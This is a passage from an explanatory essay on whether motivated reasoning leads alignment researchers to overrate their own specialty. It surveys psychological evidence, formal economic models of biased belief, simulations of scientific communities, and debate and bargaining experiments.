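# Motivated reasoning in alignment researchers' judgments about their own specialty

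## What the claim is, and four ways to explain it

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and also the research field that works on it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, defined it more simply in an October 2025 keynote as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. Edmund Lau wrote up the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving added that this definition leaves a good deal unspecified, starting with which humans and what "want" means. He estimated that the whole field had put in a few thousand person-years of work so far, most of it on a handful of approaches.

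*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), an overview of techniques against catastrophic risk, sorts them into "forward" and "backward" methods. Forward methods try to make a system safe through its training and design. Backward methods, such as monitoring and adversarial testing, limit the harm from an imperfectly aligned system. Individual researchers tend to work on something narrower. A researcher's specialty is the line of research they trained in and are known for. Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how capable agents reason and what could make them safe. It includes "agent foundations", the study of what agents and goals are. Interpretability research aims to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave.

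People who trained in an area tend to say that the area is the crucial one. This is easy to see among researchers who come to alignment from another discipline. Boeglin (2026), a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, argues for a "law-first approach" in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*. He thinks people who work on alignment treat the problem as more peculiar to AI than it is, since the law has spent centuries on similar problems, such as how to keep an agent loyal to the person it acts for. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make a case for the cognitive and social sciences in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They argue that alignment is "largely, a human problem" because human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, from curating the data to overseeing the system in use. Boeglin notes that many others have also proposed solutions, including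 ethicists, microeconomists, standard-setting bodies and social choice theorists (who study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision).

Whether an argument is right doesn't depend on who makes it. Boeglin responds to the objections that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and built around humans, and a reader can judge his answers without knowing where he works. But if several groups each hold that their own area matters most, at most one of them is right. The own-specialty gap measures this disagreement as the difference between how important specialists rate their own area and how important other informed researchers rate it. If interpretability researchers give interpretability 8 out of 10 and informed researchers in other areas give it 6, the gap is 2, but this doesn't show which group is mistaken.

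### "What I should work on" and "what alignment needs most"

People easily confuse "this is what I should work on", a claim about one person, with "this is what alignment needs most", a claim about a whole field, because a good reason for taking a job sounds much like a good reason for thinking the job is important.

A small calculation shows how they differ. Let the value of a year's work be the importance of the problem multiplied by the researcher's productivity on it. A researcher's personal fit for a problem is how productive they would be on it. Suppose theory has an importance of 10 and interpretability 6. Researcher A has a productivity of 2 in theory and 5 in interpretability, and researcher B has a productivity of 3 in both.

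| | Theory (importance 10) | Interpretability (importance 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 10 × 2 = 20 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Researcher B | 10 × 3 = 30 | 6 × 3 = 18 |

A should do interpretability and B should do theory, but A is wrong to say that interpretability matters most. A has a comparative advantage in interpretability, meaning that A's productivity there, relative to the alternatives, is higher than that of the other people who could do the work. A is two and a half times as productive in interpretability as in theory, while B is equally productive in both. The pair produce 60 units of value a year if A does interpretability and B does theory, compared with 50 if both do theory and 48 if both do interpretability.

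A would have reason to switch only if theory were more than two and a half times as important as interpretability. Interpretability is therefore the right job for A whether the ratio of theory's importance to interpretability's is 10 to 6, 10 to 10 or 6 to 10. An observer who knows only what A chose learns little about which field matters more.

A can therefore also hold a false belief about the field without reducing A's own output. Say A comes to think the figures are reversed, with interpretability at 10 and theory at 6. A still does interpretability and still produces 30. The belief does damage when A advises B, or sits on the panel that funds B. On A's figures, B would produce 30 in interpretability and 18 in theory, so B moves to interpretability, and B's real output falls from 30 to 18.

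The calculation treats importance as fixed, but the value of one more person on a problem usually falls as others join. The most important field overall can therefore still be a poor place for the next recruit, which is another reason to keep the two statements separate.

### Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and lying

In motivated reasoning, a wish to reach a particular conclusion shapes how a person searches for and weighs evidence, usually without the person noticing. The standard account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the experiments of the preceding decades and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Either kind of goal affects which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person uses. For example, people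 who want to believe that they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than of their failures, and may construct theories about why their personalities suit academic life. They do not realise that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that a different wish would have led them to a different part.

Kunda argued that people cannot believe something merely because they want to. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the desired conclusion only if they can find enough evidence to support it. They often give it up when the arguments against it are strong. An interpretability researcher could not conclude that interpretability has already made AI safe, however much they wanted to, because they would have no evidence to build a case from. But they could conclude that interpretability is the field's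 best hope, because informed people can make a respectable case for that, and an equally respectable one for several rival approaches.

The need for a plausible justification also separates motivated reasoning from lying. Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes the conclusion and can defend it, often well. Sincerity is therefore no evidence against motivated reasoning, and suggesting that someone's reasoning is motivated is not accusing them of dishonesty.

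Confirmation bias means favouring what one already believes, whatever the cause, and motivated reasoning is one cause. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving to alignment in 2022, lists others in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026): different starting beliefs, distrust of sources from the opposing side, and a general preference for beliefs that fit together.

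Kunda describes an experiment by Snyder and Cantor in which people's judgments were biased even though they had no evident stake in the answer. Subjects read a long account of a person's behaviour. Some days later, they were asked to report the relevant facts and judge whether the person would suit a job, which for some subjects called for an extravert and for others an introvert. Each group reported more facts in favour of the job it was asked about, and thought the person better suited to that job than the other group did. The question had influenced which facts they looked for. Kunda thought motives might do no more than lead people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true, after which they look for confirming instances, as they ordinarily do. She left open whether motives also make people search harder, and conceded that the case for her proposed mechanism was "by no means ironclad".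 The argument is still unsettled, and Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) organised their review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, around three questions that they regard as open.

### Four explanations

If a survey found a large own-specialty gap in alignment, at least four things could have produced it, and only one of them involves a motive.

The selection explanation is that people entered or stayed in a specialty because they already thought it important or made progress in it. Selection can produce a gap between specialists' ratings and other people's without any bias. Suppose ten newcomers form honest but imprecise opinions of interpretability, with five rating it 8 and five rating it 4. If those who said 8 go into interpretability and the rest go elsewhere, the specialists will rate it 4 points higher than the others, though nobody has changed their opinion. If selection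 accounts for the pattern, people should rate their specialty highly before they start training in it, those who leave should have rated it lower than those who stay, and a change in salaries or prestige should not affect the ratings of people already in the field. A less flattering form of selection by progress is streetlighting, working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on rather than because solving it matters most. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* puts this kind of selection near the centre of its account of the field.

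Specialists may also know more than outsiders. An interpretability researcher has seen which methods failed on larger models and which improved, and may have good reasons for hope that outsiders don't know about. If so, outsiders who study the same material should move towards the specialists' view, and specialists should be better than outsiders at predicting results in their own area. But specialists also know their area's dead ends, so in some areas they should give a lower rating than outsiders do. If specialists in every area rated their own area higher than outsiders did, better information would be a poor explanation of the whole pattern. Also, "most important" is a comparison, and expertise in one area covers only one side of it. Herd makes this point with the fable of the blind men and the elephant: each researcher has expertise in only some of the questions that bear on AI risk,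 and "we tend to over-apply our specialty" to the whole.

Researchers can over-apply their specialty without wanting it to win, because training teaches people what to notice. Boeglin opens with an AI assistant asked to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the weekend of the Indianapolis 500, when the room costs $1,000. He uses agency law to ask what the assistant has authority to book, whom it owes loyalty to, and how to read an instruction in light of past dealings and common commercial practice. An interpretability researcher might ask what the model internally represents about the user's wishes, and an evaluator might ask how often the model books the expensive room. These are all reasonable questions, but each makes a different specialty look like the natural place to start.

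In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) use themselves as an example of framing in psychology. Daniel Kahneman's school learns to compare experts with statistical formulas and to expect the formulas to do better. Gary Klein's school studies firefighters and nurses to find out what they notice that novices miss. After several years of joint work, the two agreed on most of the questions they thought mattered, but Kahneman was still fascinated by persistent errors and Klein still recoiled when anyone mentioned biases. If habits of framing explain the pattern in alignment, researchers' high rating of their own specialty should grow during training, persist after they move to a job where nothing depends on that rating, and weaken when they have to work through the problem in another specialty's terms.

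The last explanation is a directional motive, meaning a benefit a person gets from holding a belief whether or not it is true. For a researcher, the benefit may be income, since a grant or salary depends on others thinking the work is important. It may also be status among colleagues, an identity as someone who faces the hard problem or ships the practical fix, or a way to avoid concluding that years of work went to something secondary. This explanation makes a distinctive prediction that people should rate an area as more important once their funding or reputation depends on it, even with no new evidence about the area, and as less important once that dependence ends. They should also scrutinize unwelcome results more harshly than welcome ones, and by Kunda's limit the effect should be largest where there is the least evidence.

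All four explanations can apply to the same person. Someone picks evaluations because they seem important, learns a great deal about them, comes to see each new risk as something to measure, and ten years later has a laboratory to fund. An observer cannot then distinguish the causes from the own-specialty gap alone. Little (2025) has proved that when an observer has only a proxy for people's motives and does not know their starting beliefs, a reasoner with different starting beliefs and no motive could have reached the same opinions. Evidence about timing is more useful, as is evidence about whether judgments change when a researcher's stake changes but the facts do not.

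### Why alignment leaves room for bias

In many professions the work itself would correct an inflated opinion of one's specialty, but this depends on the setting. Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting experts' intuitions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* says there has been a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.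 An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether those conditions hold, because intuitions feel the same whether or not they come from skill.

Kahneman and Klein also found that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others, which they called fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People become more overconfident when they take knowledge that works well on one task and apply it to another where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

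Alignment research fits that description closely. An interpretability researcher can find out within days or weeks whether a proposed explanation predicts what a model does, and a theorist can find out whether a proof holds. But it may take years to learn whether either line of work makes a more capable system less dangerous, and there may never be an answer that anyone can trace back to the work. In the comments on *Defining alignment research*, an Alignment Forum post, one participant says the community tends to "hypothesize" that understanding how neural networks work helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Herd applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions to the broad questions of alignment and AI forecasting and concludes that these have little or no feedback. Evaluators are perhaps better placed, since a system's later behaviour can contradict a test result, but that teaches them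 about the test and only indirectly about whether testing lowers risk. Irving's talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, adds that there are no widely agreed arguments even for whether alignment is easy or hard. Kunda's requirement of a plausible justification rules out very little when informed people can defend either answer.

Criticism from outsiders could make up for some of the missing feedback, but the field gets less of it through journals than most sciences do. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who expect very capable AI soon see little point in waiting for journals, and the AI safety community has built its own parallel system instead. Machine learning as a whole has also mostly moved from journals to preprint servers, so AI safety differs from it only in degree.

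Nobody has measured how much bias this allows. Herd makes a rough estimate by assigning a factor to each stage of thinking (framing a question, selecting evidence, evaluating it, remembering it) and a second set of factors to the influence of colleagues. He multiplies them, then reduces the result to allow for biases that work in different directions. For his caricature of an average scientist, who reads all sides but is attached to a favourite framing, a claim that deserves 50% confidence ends up at 69%. He calls his values for framing a "pure wild guess". Without the framing values, the estimate falls to about 61%, and the values for colleagues' influence are also largely guesswork.

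## Formal models of biased belief in individuals and in research communities

Herd's estimate multiplies guessed factors, but it does not explain why a researcher would want one answer more than another. Economists have modelled this kind of preference. In their models, a person gains a welcome belief but makes worse decisions as a result. These models show what would have to be true for years of training to inflate a person's opinion of their specialty, and what an observer would then see, but they cannot establish that this happens.

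### How past investment can raise the value of a belief

George Akerlof and William Dickens built an early model of this kind in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with their actions. Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs because they can choose what to read and whom to ask, and that beliefs persist once adopted.

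Workers in the model take a dangerous job in a first period, when no safety equipment exists. In a second period, equipment worth its price comes on the market. Workers who admit the danger spend the first period afraid. Those who persuade themselves that the job is safe avoid this fear, but they still believe it is safe in the second period, so they see no reason to buy the equipment.

In a simplified example, a worker can believe only that a job is dangerous or that it is safe. Suppose fear over the first period is as bad for the worker as losing 8 units of money, safety equipment costs 4, and working without it brings an expected loss of 10 from accidents. A worker who accepts the danger loses 12 in total, 8 from fear and 4 for the equipment. Denying the danger brings only the expected loss of 10, so the worker is better off in denial, even though this means refusing equipment worth more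 than twice its price. If fear were equivalent to a loss of only 5, accepting the danger would bring a total loss of 9, and the worker would buy the equipment. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a law requiring safety equipment can leave such workers better off. It would in this example, because the worker could keep believing the job is safe and lose only the 4 spent on equipment. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, groups their model with others in which people give up material gains to hold more pleasant beliefs.

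The dangerous job corresponds to a researcher's specialty, which may turn out to be secondary. The fear corresponds to a nagging doubt about having given it so many years, and the safety equipment to any feasible protection against being wrong, such as learning a second area or asking outsiders to review the research agenda. A researcher who has dismissed the doubt has no reason to take these precautions, while a newcomer who hasn't spent years in the specialty might.

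The comparison is loose, since Akerlof and Dickens's workers settle on a belief before they can act on it, while a researcher sees new results every month. It also understates the problem, because the workers suffer the accidents themselves, but if a specialty matters less than its practitioners think, most of the harm falls on the people who needed the other work done. Suppose nine-tenths of the accident loss in the example fell on other people. A self-interested worker would not pay 4 to avoid a personal loss of 1, whatever they believed about the danger. The comfortable belief would then leave the worker no worse off, so even slight discomfort would be enough to produce it.

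Nothing in this model makes the belief more valuable after twenty years than after one. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011) provides a reason it could be. It assumes that people are partly unsure of their own deep values, remember past feelings imperfectly, and infer what they value from their past choices. People also own a stock of some asset and enjoy anticipating its future worth to them, which depends on those values. An earlier version, *Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, lists wealth, career, family and culture as examples of such assets. A person may therefore invest more in the asset partly to have evidence that it matters to them.

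The more training researchers have in a specialty, the more tempted they are to believe it is important. Suppose each year of training is worth 3 to a researcher if the specialty is important and 1 if it is not. Raising their confidence in its importance from 50% to 80% adds 0.6 per year of training, or 1.2 for someone with two years and 6 for someone with ten. If they could gain that confidence by turning down a good offer in another area, and doing so meant giving up 4, only the researcher with ten years of training would find it worthwhile.

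Bénabou and Tirole call this escalating commitment: people with a large stock keep investing even when the return on further investment is low. They also found that such investment rises when objective information is scarce, as it is in alignment, because people then learn more from their own choices. But people in their model are uncertain about how much they value something, whereas a researcher who says interpretability is the field's bottleneck is making a claim about the world. Applying the model to such claims requires also assuming that people confuse what they value with what is true, or that they value their training only if the claim is true.

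On either account, a researcher's rating of their own area should rise with the years they have invested in it. But motivated reasoning is not the only possible cause of such a rise, because researchers also learn more about the area over those years, and those who think less of it are more likely to leave.

### Trading accuracy against a preferred answer

Andrew Little, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes a person's stake in a conclusion as given and models how it affects their beliefs. In his 2019 paper, the person settles on the single conclusion that maximizes the sum of its log probability given the evidence and the value they place on holding it. *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (Little 2022), a note he marked as preliminary, describes a version in which the person assigns a probability to each possible conclusion.

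Let q(i) be the probability that an unbiased reading of the evidence gives to possibility i, p(i) the probability the person ends up with, and v(i) how much the person likes believing i. The person's beliefs are those that maximise

Σ v(i) p(i) − Σ p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)]

The first sum is the directional motive, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The divergence is zero when the person believes exactly what the evidence supports and grows as their beliefs depart from it, so it acts as a penalty for inaccuracy. Little does not assume that anyone consciously does this calculation.

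Since the probabilities must add up to 1, maximising means that v(i) − log[p(i)/q(i)] has to come out the same for every possibility. If it were higher for one of them, the person could do better by shifting some probability towards it. Rearranging gives

p(i) = q(i)e^v(i) / Σ q(j)e^v(j)

The person multiplies each possibility's probability by a factor that depends on how pleasant it is, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With two possibilities, this multiplies the odds of the favoured one, possibility 1, by e^(v(1) − v(2)), where v measures how pleasant each possibility is.

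Suppose the evidence supports a 30% probability that a researcher's specialty is the field's bottleneck, and the directional value is 1 for believing this and 0 for believing the opposite. Multiplying the odds of 3 to 7 (0.43) by e (about 2.72) gives odds of 1.16, or a probability of about 54%. On the quantity being maximised, an honest 30% scores 0.30, a belief of 54% scores 0.42, and certainty scores −0.20. The researcher therefore does best by moving only part of the way towards the answer they want. The factor of e is an illustration, and nobody has measured one for alignment researchers.

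The same factor changes a belief little when the evidence is lopsided. It raises a probability of 1% to just under 3%, and 95% to 98%, but it raises 50% to 73%. Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning therefore follows from the arithmetic, because a motive shifts belief most where informed people could defend either answer.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, models the trade-off differently, treating a belief as an unconscious bet, after Pascal's argument for believing in God. The mind first works out the probabilities, then adopts the hypothesis with the higher expected payoff, which depends partly on whether the hypothesis turns out to be true. Suppose believing that one's specialty is central is worth 10 if it is and 4 if it isn't, while believing it secondary is worth 6 if that is right and 0 if wrong. If the probability that the specialty is central is 30%, the flattering belief has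 an expected payoff of 5.8 against 4.2, and the researcher adopts it. At 12.5%, the payoffs are 4.75 and 5.25, and the researcher gives it up. The belief switches abruptly in Rigoli's model and changes gradually in Little's, but in both, strong enough evidence overcomes the desire to hold it.

### What disagreement between specialists cannot prove

In Little's model, a motivated reasoner can't be identified by how they respond to new evidence. Suppose the researcher at 54% meets evidence that is three times as likely if the specialty is not the bottleneck as if it is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, divides the odds by 3. An unbiased reading lowers the odds from 3:7 to 1:7, or 12.5%. The motive again multiplies the odds by e, giving 0.39, or 28%. An unbiased researcher who started at 54% would also end at 28% after seeing this evidence.

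Suppose a researcher with no stake in the specialty began at 54%, perhaps because a trusted teacher had told them it was crucial. Dividing their odds of 1.16 by 3 gives 0.39, so they also end at 28%.

| Researcher | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No stake, starts at 30% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Stake worth a factor of e, evidence supports 30% | 54% | 28% |
| No stake, starts at 54% | 54% | 28% |

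The match holds for any numbers. The motivated researcher's odds are the starting odds, times the strength of the evidence, times a factor for the motive. For the researcher without a stake, that last factor is already part of the starting odds. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, the two agree whatever the evidence is and however much of it arrives. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, calls the researcher without a stake the "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" of the motivated one. He concludes that comparing how people with different starting beliefs respond to information has "no diagnostic value in detecting motivated reasoning".

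A researcher can therefore be open to unwelcome evidence and still be biased by a motive. The motivated researcher in the table moved 26 points on such evidence, further than the unmotivated one who started at 30%. Motives can also make beliefs respond less to evidence. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models voters and finds that directional motives weaken the link between a politician's performance and what voters believe about it. Researchers also can't show that they are unmotivated by setting out the starting assumptions and evidence that lead to their view, because Little's result implies that anyone with a directional motive of this form could produce an equally tidy reconstruction.

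Harsh treatment of unwelcome results is also ambiguous evidence of bias. Little's account separates core beliefs, about which a person wants a particular answer, from auxiliary beliefs, about which they do not care. A motive attached to a core belief can distort the auxiliary ones, because the person wants their beliefs to be consistent. In his example, a reader who likes a politician sees a newspaper report that she is corrupt and decides that the newspaper is biased.

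The same thing can happen to a test of a research approach. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that their specialty is the bottleneck and an 80% probability that a planned test of it is sound. A sound test goes badly 20% of the time if the specialty is the bottleneck and 80% of the time if it isn't. An unsound test goes badly half the time in either case. If the test goes badly, an unbiased person gives the specialty 26% and still thinks the test 80% likely to be sound. If bias multiplies the odds on the specialty by e, the researcher gives the specialty 49% and the test 74%. The researcher now trusts the test less, although the bias concerns only the specialty. But a researcher with no stake who was 73% sure of the specialty beforehand would reach the same two figures, because someone who sincerely thinks an approach works has good reason to doubt a test that contradicts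 it.

If interpretability researchers and theorists read the same paper, draw opposite lessons and each find fault with the other's methods, an observer can conclude that their starting points differ, but not whether those starting points came from motives, teaching or years of experience. Little's theorem covers only motives that act as a fixed multiplier, so other forms of bias could leave different traces. But Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point to a wider difficulty. To say that someone has updated wrongly, an observer must know how much the evidence should have moved them, and nobody knows this for most real evidence.

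Varying only the motive avoids this problem. If researchers give a random half of a group a stake in one answer and show everyone the same evidence, the average starting belief will be the same in both halves. If those with the stake then end at 54% and the rest at 30%, different starting points cannot explain the gap. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree on the need to manipulate the motive experimentally, though he argues that earlier studies had not done so cleanly. Nobody randomly assigns doctoral students to alignment specialties, and even if someone did, the students would then learn different things, so they would not see the same evidence. The nearest natural equivalent would be a funder that opened or closed a programme for reasons unrelated to its results.

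Varying the order of information is another way to test for motivated reasoning. A Bayesian should reach the same final belief whatever order the same information arrives in. If people who learn which answer benefits them before they read the evidence end up further towards that answer than people who learn it afterwards, the stake has probably changed how they read. Little and Nunnari built their experiments on this idea. The test detects fewer kinds of bias than randomising the stake does, because a bias that acts as a fixed multiplier produces no order effect. The researcher in the table finishes at 28% whether the factor of e comes before the evidence or after it. An order effect points to selective attention or memory. Little and Nunnari add that it can also arise without motives, since people tend to remember the first and last items on any list better than those in the middle.

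### Whether stubborn specialists harm the field

In all of the models so far, the researcher is given the evidence. In practice, researchers decide which evidence will exist by choosing what to work on. Bronnikov has extended Little's framework to people who choose what information to acquire, and philosophers of science have studied how such choices affect a whole community. Some of them concluded that a community can benefit from members who are individually a little unreasonable.

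Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) describes a community with a fixed number of scientists and more than one method for solving a problem. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, but each extra person eventually adds less. If every scientist wants only to use the most promising method, and they all agree on which it is, nobody will try the others. The community would often have a better chance of solving the problem if its scientists were spread across the methods.

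Suppose ten researchers choose between two approaches, only one of which can succeed. With n people, the first has a success chance of 0.6n/(n + 2) and the second 0.3n/(n + 2). The chances for the community as a whole are then:

| People on the first approach | People on the second approach | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 65% |
| 6 | 4 | 65% |
| 2 | 8 | 54% |
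| 0 | 10 | 25% |

The best split is six researchers on the first approach and four on the second, by a fraction of a percentage point. Kitcher suggested that impure motives, such as the wish for fame, can bring a community close to it. If researchers care about credit, and those on the successful approach share it equally, then with seven on the first approach and three on the second, each person on the first can expect 6.7% of the credit and each person on the second 6%. Nobody gains by moving, so this split is stable, and it is only one researcher away from the best one.

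Inflated beliefs could have the same effect. If four of the ten scientists sincerely overrated the second approach and stayed with it for that reason, the community would reach its best split without a prize. But credit-seekers have a reason to stop joining an approach, since each new arrival shrinks the others' share, while people who join out of conviction don't have that reason to stop. If the conviction spread to eight of the ten, the chance of success would drop to 54%. Kitcher also assumed that the scientists know how promising each method is, whereas alignment researchers don't agree on how promising their specialties are.

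Kevin Zollman dropped that assumption in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), where scientists learn which method is better as they work. His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Some researchers had suspected that bacteria caused them, but in 1954 a large study of stomach biopsies found no bacteria, and medicine largely abandoned the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right, so a sensible response to the 1954 result had delayed the field by about thirty years.

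In Zollman's simulations, each scientist uses the method they currently think is better, runs a batch of trials, and sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. A community can settle on the worse method through bad luck. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the established one 50%, but only four of the new method's first ten trials succeed. A scientist who began with almost no opinion (as if they had seen one success and one failure) now estimates the new method's success rate at 5 in 12, or 42%, and returns to the established method. If everyone sees the same ten trials and does the same, no one will test the new method again, so the community will never discover its error.

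One stubborn scientist can prevent this. Suppose this person starts out as confident in the new method as if they had already seen 60 successes in 100 trials. The bad run lowers their estimate only to 64 in 110, or 58%, so they keep testing the method. If their next 100 trials bring 60 successes, their colleagues' estimate rises to 65 in 112, also 58%, and the colleagues return to the method. The stubborn scientist had no better evidence than anyone else, but their excess confidence led them to run an experiment that the rest of the community would not have run.

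Zollman found that a community could keep both methods in use long enough to learn which was better if its members either had limited access to one another's results or started with extreme beliefs, which made them hard to persuade. When both conditions held, members disagreed indefinitely and the group did not converge on the better method. His title uses the word "transient" because the community benefits from disagreement that lasts a while and then ends.

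Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran this kind of model over a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helped mainly where learning was hard, with few scientists, small batches of data, or methods of nearly equal quality. Alignment is a small field with a hard problem, so it may fall within that range. It may also have the combination that Zollman found harmful, if its specialties are both attached to their own approaches and inattentive to each other's results.

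*Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2024) simulates scientists with confirmation bias. In the moderate version, scientists may accept any result, but the more surprising it is given their current beliefs, the less likely they are to accept it. Groups with this bias often learned better than groups without it because, as in Zollman's work, their members did not abandon a promising option after a bad run of results. In the stronger version, scientists ignore any result that is surprising enough. These groups learned worse than groups without the bias, and some scientists stayed on the worse option permanently.

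Their agents favour whatever they currently believe, so if enough evidence overcomes this bias to change their minds, they become biased towards their new belief. A specialist with a career at stake instead has a directional motive, which favours the same conclusion even if their beliefs change. Someone whose salary depends on evaluations will have the same reason to rate evaluations highly after ten discouraging results as before them.

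The effect on the field depends on how the motive works, which Little's model can again help show. Suppose a specialty is not in fact the bottleneck, and that of every ten relevant results six go against it and four go for it. Each result should multiply the odds that it is the bottleneck by 2/3 or 3/2, so ten results should cut those odds by more than half. A researcher whose motive inflates the odds by a fixed factor of e will lag behind an unmotivated colleague by about twelve results, but their odds will keep falling. Zollman's communities benefit from this kind of temporary stubbornness. If a researcher instead counts two unfavourable results as one, the same ten results raise their odds by half, and every further batch raises them again, so they grow more certain of a falsehood the more they learn. Little suspected this in his 2022 note, which said that misreading the evidence can clearly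 keep people from the truth in the long run, even if starting in the wrong place may not.

A lag of twelve results matters little if results come weekly. In Zollman's simulations, results come every round, everyone can see whether each trial succeeded, and the outcome measures exactly what the community wants to know. Alignment researchers get quick feedback only on narrower questions, and they have no common scale for comparing an interpretability result with a theorem about idealised agents. If a result that bears on whether the work lowers risk comes only once every few years, a bias that is harmless in the model could last longer than a researcher's career.

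The simulated scientists also agree on what they have seen. Two neighbours who look at the same trial record the same result, whereas one alignment researcher may see a failed experiment as a reason to abandon a method and another may see it as a reason to try the method at a larger scale. Shared data cannot settle a disagreement between people who interpret it differently, and the case for stubbornness in these models depends on disagreements being settled. It also depends on having enough time. A community that keeps several approaches alive takes longer to agree but has a better chance of being right eventually, so this strategy suits it poorly if it has to choose before the evidence is in.

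## Experiments that give people a stake and measure what they come to believe

Alignment researchers choose their own specialties, so they could think highly of a specialty because people who already favored it were more likely to enter it. Assigning a stake at random rules out this explanation, along with the differences in starting belief behind Little's equivalence result, because people who already liked a position are equally likely to be assigned to either side.

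### Debaters who argue a randomly chosen side

University debating tournaments already give people a stake in one side of a question. The organisers announce a motion, such as that states should fund geoengineering aggressively, randomly assign each team to argue for or against it, and give the teams 15 minutes to prepare. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, covering 19 motions. The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, just before each debate, and just after it, before they heard who had won.

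In the surveys, debaters first estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, where the statement would help one side if it were. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated the probability that the side supporting the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. Leaving out their own debate meant that their answers reflected how strong they thought the case was, not how well they thought they could argue it. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work favoured one side of the motion. Accurate answers to the two probability questions improved their chance of a cash prize.

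At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides had the same factual beliefs. The table shows the gap that opened afterwards, measured as the average for debaters supporting the motion minus the average for those opposing it.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the supporting side wins elsewhere (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online tournaments only) |
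| Donation (nine steps) | 0.10 of a step, not clearly different from zero | 0.20 of a step |

The pre-debate gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The result for donations is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), covered only two tournaments and reported that debaters became more willing to donate to causes on their side. After the team added two online tournaments, the pre-debate shift in donations was no longer clear. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question, which came last and was the most complicated.

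Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably close the gaps between the two sides, even though the average number of opposing arguments debaters could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Their politics also divided them on the facts, but that gap shrank from 4.6 points before the debate to 1.4 points afterwards. Many had just argued against their own politics, so the debate did not reinforce the political gap, but it gave every debater another hour's practice in defending their assigned side. At the online tournaments, the effect of the assigned side on factual beliefs was still about 80% of its post-debate size the next day.

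Raising the prize for a correct answer from €5 to €50 made no clear difference to the bias. The gap in factual beliefs did not shrink, and the gap in confidence fell by an amount that could have been due to chance. The bias arose partly because debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and did not fully allow for their one-sided search. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence.

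The debating community knows about the bias. The tournament's adjudicators, who were experienced debaters, predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs at the online tournaments; the actual gap was 7.8. Their prediction for confidence was almost exactly right. If people who can predict the effect this well still show it, a researcher who has read about motivated reasoning has little reason to assume they are immune.

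### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer had pairs of students read the same material from a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the material, and others learned them afterwards. Before negotiating, each student said what settlement would be fair and predicted what a judge would award, with a payment for accuracy.

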